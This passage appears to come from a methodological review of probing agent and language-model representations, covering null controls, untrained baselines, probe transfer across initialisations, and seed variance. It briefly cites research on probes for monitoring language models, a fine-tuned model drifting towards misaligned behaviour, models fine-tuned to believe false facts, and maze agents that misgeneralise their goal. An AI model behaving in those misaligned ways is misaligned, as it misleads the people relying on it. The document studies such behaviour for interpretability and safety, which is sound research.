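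Sensitivity to the landmark, a pink wall, dipped early in training, and it dipped least in the agents that saw the wall most often. Later the order reversed, and the agents that had met the open shortcut most often, and so the landmark least often, responded most strongly to the landmark. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using the landmark for navigation builds a stronger representation than mere exposure does. Exposure alone doesn't easily explain the reversal, but $p$ controls the landmark and the shortcut together, so the design can't separate the effect of seeing the landmark less from the effect of having a shortcut to use. Every agent also saw the pink wall in at least a fifth of its episodes, so none learned without it. A twin agent trained with a white wall in the same place, which opened just as often, would have been a suitable null.

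Their replay experiment is the most useful part here. They had found that the memory layer increasingly separated journeys through the shortcut from journeys by the long way, and that the amount of separation differed between agents trained with different $p$. When they fed every agent the same moves, the separation still grew with training, but the differences between values of $p$ shrank or vanished. The environment's apparent effect on the network was therefore partly an effect on the agents' behaviour.

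In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) bases each task on a small machine with a few states, and each symbol in a stream updates the machine's state. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. It chooses about half of the symbols, the environment draws the others at random, and the agent earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. A linear probe predicts the state from the agent's recurrent network, and its score is how much better it does than always guessing the most common state.

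This study has the most controls of the three. A network of the same architecture, trained directly on the true state, learned it perfectly, so a low probe score reflects the agent's failure to learn the state, not a lack of capacity. Allchin also checked the probe on control tasks and repeated the probing on data from random play. The closest equivalent to a null agent comes from an extra channel that shows a symbol identifying the current state with probability $\beta$ and noise otherwise. An additional loss trains the agent to predict this channel. In a task that requires tracking a remainder on division by five, the probe gap was 0.14 at $\beta = 0$, where the channel is pure noise, and 0.47 when one symbol in ten was informative. With the loss removed and the seeds matched, the informative channel alone gave 0.38. These results separate the effect of informative observations from that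 of the extra loss, but they do not isolate the effect of reward, because the state determined the reward in every condition.

Allchin's comparison with language models shows why the split needs its untrained term. On short versions of the same task, a probe on a frozen Qwen model with three billion parameters scored 0.61, against 0.20 for chance. After reinforcement learning, the gap over chance was between 0.30 and 0.43, about the same as before. Comparing the trained model only with chance would suggest that it had learned the state during training, but it showed no measurable gain over its own $\theta_0$.

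*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) compares training objectives instead of environments. The input is a small image with a patch in one corner that is either on or off. The experiments independently vary whether the agent's action changes the patch and whether the patch determines the right action, and so the reward. When the agent can't affect the patch, the environment redraws it at random at every step, so the agent can see the patch's current state but can't predict the next one.

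The crossed design includes a null in which a patch is present but irrelevant. With an objective that learns partly from rewards, probes decoded a patch the agent couldn't control with accuracy 1.00 when the patch mattered and 0.52 when it didn't, where guessing gives 0.50. The gap of 0.48 is due to relevance. With an objective that reconstructs the whole image, accuracy was 1.00 in both cases, so the perfect decodability is a generic effect. Objectives that only predict their own future representations scored about 0.5 in both.

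This comparison lacks an untrained encoder. A linear probe could probably decode a bright corner patch from a random network. If so, training with the predictive objectives erased information that was there at the start, as the paper's title implies. If the patch was not decodable at $\theta_0$, training only failed to add it. Pendharkar describes the encoder as "byte-identical" across objectives, but the check behind this phrase compares the names and shapes of the weights, not their initial values.

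| Control | Liu and Borisyuk | Allchin | Pendharkar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | New random weights for each agent | Matched seeds in the comparison with and without the extra loss | Same architecture and three seeds for each objective |
| Untrained network | None; measurement begins once agents have started to learn | Frozen model, for the language models only | None |
| Null condition | None without the landmark | Extra channel carrying only noise | Patch that doesn't affect the reward |
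| Common evaluation data | Same starting positions; one agent's moves replayed through all | Random play, in addition to each agent's own episodes | Separate evaluation seed |
| Reference for the score | Comparison across values of $p$ | Commonest state, control tasks, fully supervised network | Chance, supervised encoder, reconstruction |

### Signs of a faulty null

An undertrained null agent makes the environment's contribution look too large, because it has not yet acquired the generic skills that the subtraction should remove. Allchin's results show how much training length can matter. With a weak learning algorithm, an agent on a task of counting remainders modulo three earned about as much as random play, and its probe gap was 0.02. Five times as much training raised the gap to 0.34 and brought the reward close to the best possible. A null agent may be undertrained if its reward is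 near that of random play or still rising when training stops. Longer training doesn't always help, since the same fivefold increase changed nothing on parity.

In the wind grid, the wind agent is more at risk of being undertrained, because still air is easier. Its twin, trained in still air, may reach its best crossing time early and improve little in the remaining updates. Training each agent until its reward levels off would give the two different numbers of updates, and even then their memories may not have settled. In the maze of Lambrechts and colleagues, the information in the memory kept changing long after the agent had found the best policy. Plotting both agents' probe scores at several checkpoints shows whether the gap is stable or depends on when training stopped. Liu and Borisyuk's agents took varying amounts of time to reach the target at all, so the researchers counted training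 steps from each agent's first clear improvement. This makes the curves comparable if, as they assume, the earlier training leaves no lasting trace in the network.

A null that leaks the variable instead makes the environment's contribution look too small. In Pendharkar's study, one objective trained the network to infer the action taken between two successive images. With random actions, its accuracy on the uncontrollable patch was 0.52. Accuracy rose to 1.00 when the actions came from a policy that usually responded correctly to the patch, because the actions then contained information about it. A null wind agent trained to imitate the wind agent's moves would learn about the wind in the same way. Leaks can also come through the instructions. Mao and colleagues replaced arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy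 on real problems still rose under random rewards, from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

If the variable exists in the null world but should be impossible to infer, the researcher can test for leaks by training a large supervised model to predict the variable from everything the null agent observes. The model should do no better than chance. Using several nulls also helps to expose a faulty one. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a control model fine-tuned on secure code shifted towards misaligned behaviour by 0.275, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. A control like that needs investigating before anyone subtracts it.

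If the researcher fits each probe to the agent's own episodes, the probe's score reflects the agent's behaviour as well as its memory, because an agent that steers into a few familiar situations makes the probe's task easier. When Allchin switched from the agents' own episodes to random play, ten more of the 153 randomly generated machines fell below the threshold for a successful probe. On the division-by-five task, the probe's share of the possible improvement over guessing fell from 0.48 to 0.26. A gap between wind agent and null agent that changes sharply with the choice of recordings also mixes behaviour with memory. The main result should come from recordings of a neutral walker, used for both agents, and a secondary result from each agent's own episodes.

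Tuning the probe on the wind agent alone inflates its lead over the null agent, just as it inflates the lead over the untrained network. In one analysis, He and colleagues picked the best readout for each checkpoint after scoring all the items, and they describe the result as an upper envelope chosen after the fact. Such a figure is acceptable as a bound but misleading if only one side of a comparison is scored this way. The researcher can check for an inflated lead by choosing the settings on the null agent instead and seeing whether the gap shrinks. To prevent it, the researcher can search the same settings separately for each agent, using episodes set aside for that purpose and leaving the test episodes untouched until the end. Allchin chose the layer for the language-model probes in this way, on validation episodes separate from those that produced the reported scores.

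## Applying one network's probe to another

Every comparison so far has used a separate probe for each network. In probe transfer, a researcher instead fits a probe on agent A, freezes it, and applies it unchanged to the activations of agent B. If A's probe still predicts the wind direction correctly on B, the two memories encode the wind along nearly the same axis, which separately fitted probes can't show. Successful transfer is weak evidence that the agents learned the same thing from their two environments if both began at the same $\theta_0$, and failed transfer is similarly weak evidence that they learned different things if they didn't.

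### Transfer between agents with the same start

In the invented example, north and south winds lay 1.0 apart along the probe's axis in the steady-wind agent and 1.05 apart in the changing-wind agent. Of each gap, 0.6 came from the initial weights and 0.3 from general practice in a grid.

A probe fitted on the steady-wind agent puts its boundary midway between the two class averages. Along the same axis, the gap between the averages is 1.05 in the changing-wind agent, 0.9 in a null agent and 0.6 in the untrained network. If the midpoint stays the same and the scatter around each average is similar, the frozen probe will work on all three, including the untrained network and the null agent, which never encountered wind.

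To first order, agents with the same initialisation differ only through the environment-specific changes $\delta$ and random variation in training $\nu$. A probe trained on agent A therefore fails on agent B only if one of these disturbs the axis it reads. If the probe works on B, the disturbance was small, but this does not show whether either environment contributed anything to that axis. To find out, the researcher applies the same frozen probe to the untrained network and to the null agent.

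Applying a probe fitted at $\theta_0$ to the trained agent is also useful. If it scores almost as well as a refitted probe, training left the axis where it was. A low score is harder to interpret, because a random network encodes the wind weakly across many units. The probe may rely on a combination of units that training disrupted, even if other combinations still encode the wind.

### Three units in a different order

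When the agents start from different weights, applying one agent's probe to another can go wrong, as an example with three memory units shows. Let $e$ be the number of cells the wind has pushed the agent east, negative for west. In agent A, unit 1 holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(e)$, unit 2 holds $\mathrm{ReLU}(-e)$, and unit 3 holds the distance to the right edge, here 5. A probe with weights $(1,-1,0)$ gives a positive score for an east wind and a negative score for a west wind.

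Agent B has the same three units as agent A, in the order 3, 1, 2. Its outgoing weights are reordered the same way, so its outputs are identical to A's. With outgoing weights $(1,2,1)$ in A and $(1,1,2)$ in B, both agents output 7 when $e=2$ and 9 when $e=-2$.

| Wind | A's memory | A's probe on A | B's memory | A's probe on B | Refitted probe $(0,1,-1)$ on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, $e=2$ | (2, 0, 5) | 2, east | (5, 2, 0) | 3, east | 2, east |
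| West, $e=-2$ | (0, 2, 5) | −2, west | (5, 0, 2) | 5, east | −2, west |

Applied to B, A's probe outputs "east" every time and is right half the time, which is chance. The wind is as easy to decode from B as from A, and a probe refitted to B decodes it correctly. If B had differed from A only by a swap of units 1 and 2, A's probe would have been wrong every time. When units are swapped in a recurrent agent, the weights that carry its memory from step to step must also be rearranged to match, so that its behaviour stays identical at every step.

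A layer of 128 units can be ordered in more than $10^{215}$ ways, so a probe trained on one network will probably fail when applied unchanged to another with an independent initialisation. This failure doesn't show that the second network lacks the variable the probe was trained to read.

The coordinates of two networks can differ by more than reordering. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) considers two networks whose final activations have the same number of dimensions, $d$, and feed a linear output layer. If the networks give identical output scores on every input, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) relates their final activations, provided that the activations span all $d$ dimensions and both output layers have rank $d$, so every direction of the activations affects the outputs. A probe moved from one network to the other has to be adjusted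 for this map to keep its predictions.

A language model can meet the condition on rank because it has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. A wind agent with 128 memory units has only four or five possible moves, so its output layer has rank at most five and can't meet the condition. Two wind agents could therefore behave identically even if no linear map relates their memories.

### Mapping one memory onto the other

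The usual remedy is to estimate a map between the two memories from histories that both agents have processed. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ hold the recorded memory vectors, with one row per step and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The researcher looks for the matrix $M$ that minimises

$$\lVert H_B M - H_A\rVert^2$$

and applies A's probe to B's memory after multiplying it by $M$. An orthogonal alignment allows only rotations, reflections and reorderings. Its solution, known as Procrustes alignment, is $M = UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $H_B^\top H_A$. A general linear alignment allows any matrix, so it can also stretch some directions and shrink others. For 128 units it has 16,384 free numbers, against 8,128 for the orthogonal one, and neighbouring steps of an episode are so alike that a reliable fit needs many episodes.

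Fitting $M$ by least squares and then applying the weights $w$ of A's probe gives the same result as regressing A's probe scores, $H_A w$, on B's memory. Linear alignment is therefore equivalent to training a new probe on B with A's probe as the teacher. It tends to succeed wherever a refitted probe would, including on an untrained network that happens to preserve information about the wind. An orthogonal alignment has less freedom because it keeps all distances in B's memory unchanged, so its success is stronger evidence that the two memories share an arrangement.

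Whether an orthogonal map can be enough to apply one network's probe to another depends partly on how the networks were trained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse a linear autoencoder, which uses only linear layers to compress and reconstruct its input. Many different weights reconstruct the input equally well, and their compressed representations differ by an invertible linear map. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the initial weights determine how that map stretches the representation, and more data doesn't change it.

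In their experiment, none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite data size agreed closely on distances or nearest neighbours. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples upwards. Small initial weights also produced agreement. Runs that agree on all distances differ only by an orthogonal map, while the others need a general linear map. Trained image classifiers only partly followed Shi and colleagues' predictions. For example, all 96 pairs trained on the larger dataset without weight decay agreed on nearest neighbours, contrary to the prediction. An experimenter with wind agents should fit both kinds of map.

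### The full set of runs

1. Replay one set of windy histories from a neutral walker through A, B, the null agent and the untrained network. Divide the episodes into three groups, for fitting maps, fitting probes and testing.
2. Fit a probe on A and another on B, each with its own settings. B's refitted score shows what there is to find.
3. Apply A's probe to B without changes, including any rescaling of the activations that A's probe used. Then re-estimate only the constants $b$, because a uniform shift between two memories can spoil a probe whose axis is still good.
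4. Fit an orthogonal and a linear map from B's memory to A's on the first group of episodes, without using the wind labels, and apply A's probe to the mapped memory.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the untrained network in B's place, and again with the null agent. If B started from weights of its own, both controls should come from B's $\theta_0$.
6. Exchange A and B and run everything again.

| Refitted on B | A's probe on B, raw | A's probe on B, aligned | Same treatment of the controls | Reading |
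|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Works on the untrained network | Both agents inherited the axis from $\theta_0$; no evidence about their environments |
| High | High | High | Fails on the untrained network, works on the null agent | Training in any grid from this $\theta_0$ produces the axis |
| High | High | High | Fails on both | Windy training moved both agents the same way from this $\theta_0$ |
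| High | Low | High | Works on both after alignment | The same information in different coordinates, with no sign that windy training put it there |
| High | Low | High | Fails on both after alignment | Windy training led to a similar arrangement in different coordinates |
| High | Low | Low | Any | B arranges the wind differently, or the map had too little data |
| Low | Low | Low | Any | B's memory has little linearly decodable wind |
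| Low | High | Any | Any | Suspect the refitted probe: too few episodes or poor tuning |

If A and B started from different weights, the fifth row is the table's best evidence for a common effect of the wind. In practice the scores fall between high and low, so the researcher should report them all and use the refitted score on B as the reference.

### Transfer between unrelated language models

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) applied probes trained on one language model directly to another. They could do this only between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the only two of their models with the same number of layers and activations. The probes read the activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, and predicted either the option the model would choose or the correct one. On a scale where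 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes averaged 96.6 on the model they were trained on and 48.0 on the other.

The raw scores varied widely around the average, from 19.6 to 69.5 over six versions of the datasets, two prediction tasks and two directions of transfer. A score of 19.6 means that the probe mostly ranked the classes in reverse, much as A's probe would if units 1 and 2 were swapped in B. A single transfer between two initialisations is therefore very weak evidence of how well probes transfer in general.

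Bakker and Louizos then replaced the activations with coordinates that don't depend on how a network numbers its units. They chose 300 example questions as anchors and described every new question $x$ by its angle to each anchor $a_i$,

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert},$$

where $g$ joins the activations from all layers. Reordering or rotating a network's activations changes none of these angles. In the three-unit example, the memories for east and west winds lie about 30 degrees apart in both agents. Probes on these coordinates averaged 94.0 after transfer between Llama and Mistral, without any labels from the target model.

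Anchors don't always help. When the task was to predict, 128 tokens into a solution, whether the model would solve a maths problem correctly, transferred probes scored 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe refitted on that model scored about 78.5, so the information was available but the transferred probes did not detect it. The direction of transfer can also matter. A probe from a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.2 on that model and 94.8 on the 70-billion version, while a probe from the 70-billion version scored 50.5 on the smaller one.

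Different companies trained Llama and Mistral on different data, so the models differ in far more than their initial weights. The drop from 96.6 to 48.0 illustrates how incompatible coordinates affect a probe, but it doesn't measure the effect of a new initialisation alone.

### Families of models with a common checkpoint

Fine-tuning several models from the same pretrained checkpoint is the most common shared-initialisation design, though researchers seldom describe it that way. Most of what these models can do comes from the checkpoint, so a probe that works across them may only be detecting features they inherited from it.

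Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, compared language models with versions that others had adapted to handle images or follow instructions. They fitted a probe to each attention head to tell truthful answers from hallucinated ones when the model had a text or picture to answer from, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's truth score. They then correlated these scores across all heads between pairs of models.

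Within a family, the correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. In the Vicuna family, they were still 0.51 to 0.64 when the base model and its descendants were probed with different datasets. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, they were 0.04 to 0.08. The attention heads' weights had also moved little within a family, by about 0.03 on average, compared with a distance of 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

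The contrast between families is partly due to how heads are numbered. Choi and colleagues pair each head with the head in the same position in the other model, but heads in the same position need not correspond when models are trained independently. Two models with equally many truthful heads in each layer could therefore still have a correlation near zero. The weight distance has the same weakness, because a copy of Vicuna with its heads and units reordered would also be far from the original.

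Choi and colleagues tested the idea that unrelated models hold similar information in different coordinates. They applied the Vicuna probes to Mistral and found a correlation of 0.10 between the resulting scores and Mistral's own truth scores. After a Procrustes alignment of the two models' probe weights, the correlation rose to 0.31. They conclude that the models partly share this information. The 0.31 may be too high, because they fitted the alignment to Mistral's own probes, which were trained on the labels. A map fitted on activations from separate data, as in step 4 above, avoids this problem. Vicuna and Mistral also differ in training data, so the experiment can't show that the remaining gap is due to initialisation.

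### Subtracting the base model's activations

When models share a starting checkpoint, a researcher can remove the inherited part $h_0$ by running the same input through the base and fine-tuned models and subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The difference still includes the generic effects of fine-tuning, so a sibling model fine-tuned on harmless data remains useful as a control. Subtracting an unrelated model's activations would be meaningless because the two models' units don't correspond.

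Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied the method to 33 models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, for example to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each model and its base, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations over the first five tokens. They translated the average into related words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. With the average added, a model trained on the false baking facts produced recipes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

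To test how informative the differences were, an AI agent used them to guess each model's training purpose. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models with at most five questions to each. An agent without the differences identified it for 39% with up to fifty questions.

They also tested whether the difference affects predictions by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along this direction with the base model's. Predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but improved on unrelated text in two of three models, which suggests that the models had overfitted to a theme present in every training example. Broad chat training left little or no such trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and when there was as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. With this mixing,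 one small model also learned the false facts less well.

An average difference like this can show what a model's training was about, but it would miss a code for wind direction, because a memory that moves one way for a north wind and the opposite way for a south wind has an average change of zero. For the wind agent, the researcher would instead take the difference at each step on the same histories and fit a probe to those differences.

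The difference between trained and untrained activations contains information that training removed as well as information it added. Suppose a unit is 1 in north winds and 0 in south winds before training, and 0 in both afterwards. The difference is −1 in north winds and 0 in south winds, so a probe decodes the wind direction from it perfectly even though the trained unit no longer encodes it. Reports should therefore give the scores of the trained and untrained networks alongside the score on the difference.

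### Whether independently trained networks converge

Some researchers expect networks to resemble each other even without a shared initialisation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable. If so, sharing $\theta_0$ matters less than the earlier sections suggest, because training would lead networks with different initial weights to similar encodings anyway.

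The success of anchored probes between Llama and Mistral supports this view, as does an experiment by Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They labelled each step of a model's written reasoning by whether the model could still reach the right answer without it. Then they passed the same reasoning through a second model and fitted a new probe to that model's activations. The new probe predicted the labels about as well as a probe on the original model, and the two probes mostly agreed on individual steps.

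Separate probes on the two models scored above chance, which is evidence that both models hold the information but not that they encode it in the same way. A probe on a randomly initialised network also scored above chance, though lower than those on the trained networks, so some of the shared information comes from the text and the architecture.

Researchers usually test convergence with similarity scores that need no probe. Neighbour overlap lists the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each network and reports the average fraction of the list that the networks share. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering a network's units changes neither score, so both can compare networks from different initial weights. Each needs a baseline, though, and Shi and colleagues calculate what it gives when the inputs of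 one network are shuffled so that nothing matches. Neighbour overlap then averages

$$\frac{k}{m-1}$$

for $m$ inputs, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For CKA the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{m-1},$$

where the participation ratio PR is roughly the number of directions over which a network's activations spread. With 200 wind histories and a ratio of 40 in both agents, CKA is about 0.20 by chance alone. With a ratio of 10 it is 0.05. Training that merely spreads the memory over more directions would therefore raise CKA between unrelated networks.

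Correcting for chance isn't straightforward either. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that after such a correction the rise of CKA with model size largely disappears, while that of neighbour overlap remains, and concluded that networks converge only on which inputs are close together. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss of the CKA trend at least partly to the order of operations. The correction took the highest score over all pairs of layers before subtracting chance, and the chance level of that maximum grows with the activations' spread. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though this was based on only three model sizes. At a fixed depth and with the original preprocessing, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They regard convergence on the full geometry as an open question.

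Shuffling the inputs does not measure how similar networks are before any training, which is the most important baseline for probing. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) measured this in *To Align or Not To Align* by comparing each input's ten nearest neighbours across networks. They did so while building COMPASS, a score that predicts which pretrained models will combine well.

| Networks compared | Neighbours shared, vision | Neighbours shared, language |
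|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, two random seeds, both untrained | about 0.83 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Different architecture families, both untrained | about 0.54 | about 0.35 |
| Pretrained network and untrained network | about 0.19 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Two vision networks had an overlap of 0.54, far above the chance level of 0.01, even though neither had been trained. A random layer tends to keep similar inputs close together, so both networks reflect the geometry of the inputs. The same applies to comparisons that use anchors or alignment maps. Two untrained wind agents from different $\theta_0$ may well place the recorded histories in similar relations to one another, and an aligned probe would then transfer between them.

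The overlap between untrained architecture families also predicted the overlap between their pretrained versions, with a correlation of 0.69 for vision and 0.91 for language. Some of this correlation could arise because families with similar designs were also trained similarly. Training moved the networks far from where they began (last row of the table), so the final resemblance isn't simply left over from the start.

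Shi and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the seed with four pairs of 410-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. They measured how much two models' sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapped as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images and captions. The overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models but hardly changed between the Pythia models. Networks that differ only by seed can therefore agree on fine distinctions between inputs. Showing that training produced this agreement would require the same measurements on the Pythia models at their initial weights.

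## What one initialisation can and cannot show

A researcher could run every control described so far, including the untrained network, the null agent and the transfer tests, from a single saved $\theta_0$, and the results would then rest on one draw of starting weights. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for language models in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, which compared 25 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. They argued that if the representations depend heavily on that seed, researchers may have to repeat a probing experiment over several initialisations to get reliable results. The copies agreed more in shallow layers than in deep ones, much as Mehrer and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

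### Two effects in one number

Let $s_{ei}$ be the probe score of an agent trained in environment $e$ from initialisation $i$, with every agent probed on the same windy recordings. We can write it as

$$s_{ei} = \mu + \alpha_e + \beta_i + \gamma_{ei} + \varepsilon_{ei}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all environments and initialisations. The environment effect $\alpha_e$ is how far environment $e$ moves the score on average, and $\beta_i$ is how far initialisation $i$ moves it by the same amount in every environment. The interaction $\gamma_{ei}$ is the further change specific to training in environment $e$ from initialisation $i$. The noise $\varepsilon_{ei}$ includes the randomness in a single training run and the error in measuring its score.

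In the wind grid, the effect of training could depend on the initialisation. Suppose the random memory in initialisation 1 keeps a long record of past positions, which training in wind can build on. In initialisation 2, the memory fades within three steps, and the agent learns to cross by correcting each push without working out the wind's direction. Training in wind would then raise the probe score a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

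Now subtract the null agent's score from the wind agent's, with both trained from initialisation 1:

$$s_{W1} - s_{N1} = (\alpha_W - \alpha_N) + (\gamma_{W1} - \gamma_{N1}) + (\varepsilon_{W1} - \varepsilon_{N1}).$$

Sharing $\theta_0$ removes the term $\beta_1$. The researcher can also remove the noise by training many pairs from this $\theta_0$ with fresh exploration seeds and averaging the results. That leaves the sum of an average effect and an interaction, and no further measurement at this $\theta_0$ can separate the two. A better null agent won't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one.

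The worked split in the section on null agents gave an environment contribution of 0.22. The invented gaps below show two cases in which a researcher would have got that number from the first initialisation.

| Gap between wind agent and null agent | Init. 1 | Init. 2 | Init. 3 | Init. 4 | Init. 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World with almost no interaction | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
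| World with a large interaction | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

In the second world, "training in wind makes the wind more decodable" is true of initialisation 1 but close to false as a generalisation. In both worlds, 0.22 is still the effect of windy training on networks that start from this particular $\theta_0$, and a researcher who claims only that needs no further evidence.

Some interactions come only from the measuring scale, because an initialisation from which the null agent already scores 0.88 leaves less room for a gap than one from which it scores 0.60.

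### What counts as another case

Suppose the researcher replays 2,000 episodes of 20 steps through the wind agent. A standard error computed from the resulting 40,000 memory vectors would be tiny, but it would not measure how much results vary between initialisations, because every vector came from the same weights. Similarly, measuring one person's height 40,000 times gives a very precise height for that person but does not show how tall people are in general.

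The unit to sample depends on the claim. For "this agent's memory carries the wind direction", the unit is an episode, and more episodes make the answer more certain. Extra steps within an episode help much less. For "training in wind puts the direction into an agent's memory", the unit is a trained network. If the claim is also meant to hold for other starting weights, only a new initialisation adds a case.

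Some invented numbers show how little the other kinds of repetition help. Say the gap between wind agent and null agent varies with a standard deviation of 0.08 from one initialisation to the next, 0.04 between reruns from the same $\theta_0$, and 0.02 between probes fitted and scored on fresh episodes. With $n$ initialisations, $r$ reruns of each and $m$ probe fits per rerun, the standard error of the average gap is

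$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08^2}{n} + \frac{0.04^2}{nr} + \frac{0.02^2}{nrm}} .$$

With one initialisation, one training run and one probe fit, the standard error is 0.092. Fitting the probe a hundred times reduces it to 0.089. Ten training runs from the same $\theta_0$, with a hundred fits each, reduce it only to 0.081 and require twenty trained networks. Five initialisations, with one run and one fit each, reduce it to 0.041 and require only ten networks.

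The reported error bar can be far smaller than any of these. If a researcher fits a hundred probes to one pair of agents and reports the standard error over those fits, the figure would be 0.002, which is about 45 times too small for a claim about windy training in general.

Refitting may not produce even that much spread. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed pretrained networks for brain recordings on several datasets. Where the split between fitting and test data was fixed, the probe on a frozen checkpoint gave the same score every time, so they reported one number with no error bar. That seems right, because an error bar of zero width would suggest to a casual reader that the result had held up in several tests that could have changed it.

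### A lower limit when every initialisation agrees

Suppose a researcher trains pairs of agents from $n$ initialisations and sees the effect in all of them. By a criterion fixed in advance, say a gap of at least five points, each initialisation either shows the effect or doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of all possible initialisations that would show it. The chance that $n$ independent draws all show it is $p^n$. If that chance is below 5%, the observed run of agreement would have been a surprise, so we can rule out values of $p$ that low. The smallest value that survives solves $p^n = 0.05$, which gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of

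$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Initialisations, all showing the effect | Lower limit on the share that would show it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |

An effect found with one initialisation could therefore be absent from 19 networks in 20. If five initialisations all show the effect, they support the claim that more than half of networks would show it, but not much more. Raising the lower limit on the share of networks that show it to 0.95 takes 59 initialisations, all showing the effect. If one of ten fails to show it, the formula no longer applies, and the exact binomial limit is 0.61.

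These limits assume that the researcher drew the initialisations independently from the population the claim is about. Ten agents trained from one $\theta_0$ with ten exploration seeds count as one draw, and so do ten fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint. The assumption also fails if the researcher looked at the results before deciding which seeds to report. Dropping runs that never learned to cross the grid is a milder problem, as long as the researcher restricts the claim to initialisations from which training succeeds. The limits apply to how common the effect is, by the chosen criterion, and not to its average size.

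### How much seeds have mattered in practice

The bound covers the worst case. Whether single-initialisation results are often wrong is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

In 2022 Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, as did agents from several training runs with different seeds, so such agents seemed to follow colour and ignore shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the maze so that a training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. Their first agent reproduced the published result. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 levels. Most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference.

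Ramanauskas and Şimşek then replaced the red line with a green one. Many of the 100 agents now went for the line, others still went for the gem, and most still navigated well. The agents differed because they receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and the training task doesn't strongly favour one over the other. When they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green one, the preferences split roughly evenly.

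A researcher who tested one agent with a green line could have reported that agents prefer shape or that they prefer colour, depending on the seed, and could have supported either claim with 1,000 test levels. Several seeds had agreed in the original test, and the disagreement appeared only when the test changed. So a lower limit based on agreeing initialisations applies to the effect as tested, not to a related one.

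In this study, the seed set both the initial weights and the mazes each agent trained in, so either could have decided the channel. The study also measured the agents' choices, not probe scores, although a probe for a green-channel detector would presumably find one in some of these agents and not in others. In a further batch of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying fully competent. At that rate, a sample of twenty agents would include no such agent 96% of the time.

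Jeon and colleagues measured something closer to the gap between a trained network and its control. They fine-tuned pretrained EEG networks and the same architectures from random weights, and called the difference in test score the gain from pretraining. When LaBraM was used to detect abnormal slowing, the gain was −0.060 on one seed and +0.059 ± 0.075 over five. The single seed would have suggested that pretraining hurt performance. Changing the seed on that dataset also changed which patients were in the test set, so the initial weights are only part of the cause. The comparison is cleaner for CBraMod on decoding imagined movements, where the split stayed fixed and only the random weights and the fine-tuning run changed. There the gain was +0.102 on one seed and +0.052 ± 0.030 over five, so it remained positive but was about half as large.

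Over all 30 combinations of network and dataset, 23 had a positive average gain, but only five of those gains exceeded twice their standard deviation over seeds. The same study also gives direct evidence about $\beta_i$, since two random draws of the same untrained architecture differed in probe score by 0.030 on average and by at most 0.115. On one task, detecting the brain's response to a rare event, five of the six pretrained networks beat their untrained versions by 0.032 to 0.065. With only one initialisation, gains of that size are hard to distinguish from the differences between random initialisations.

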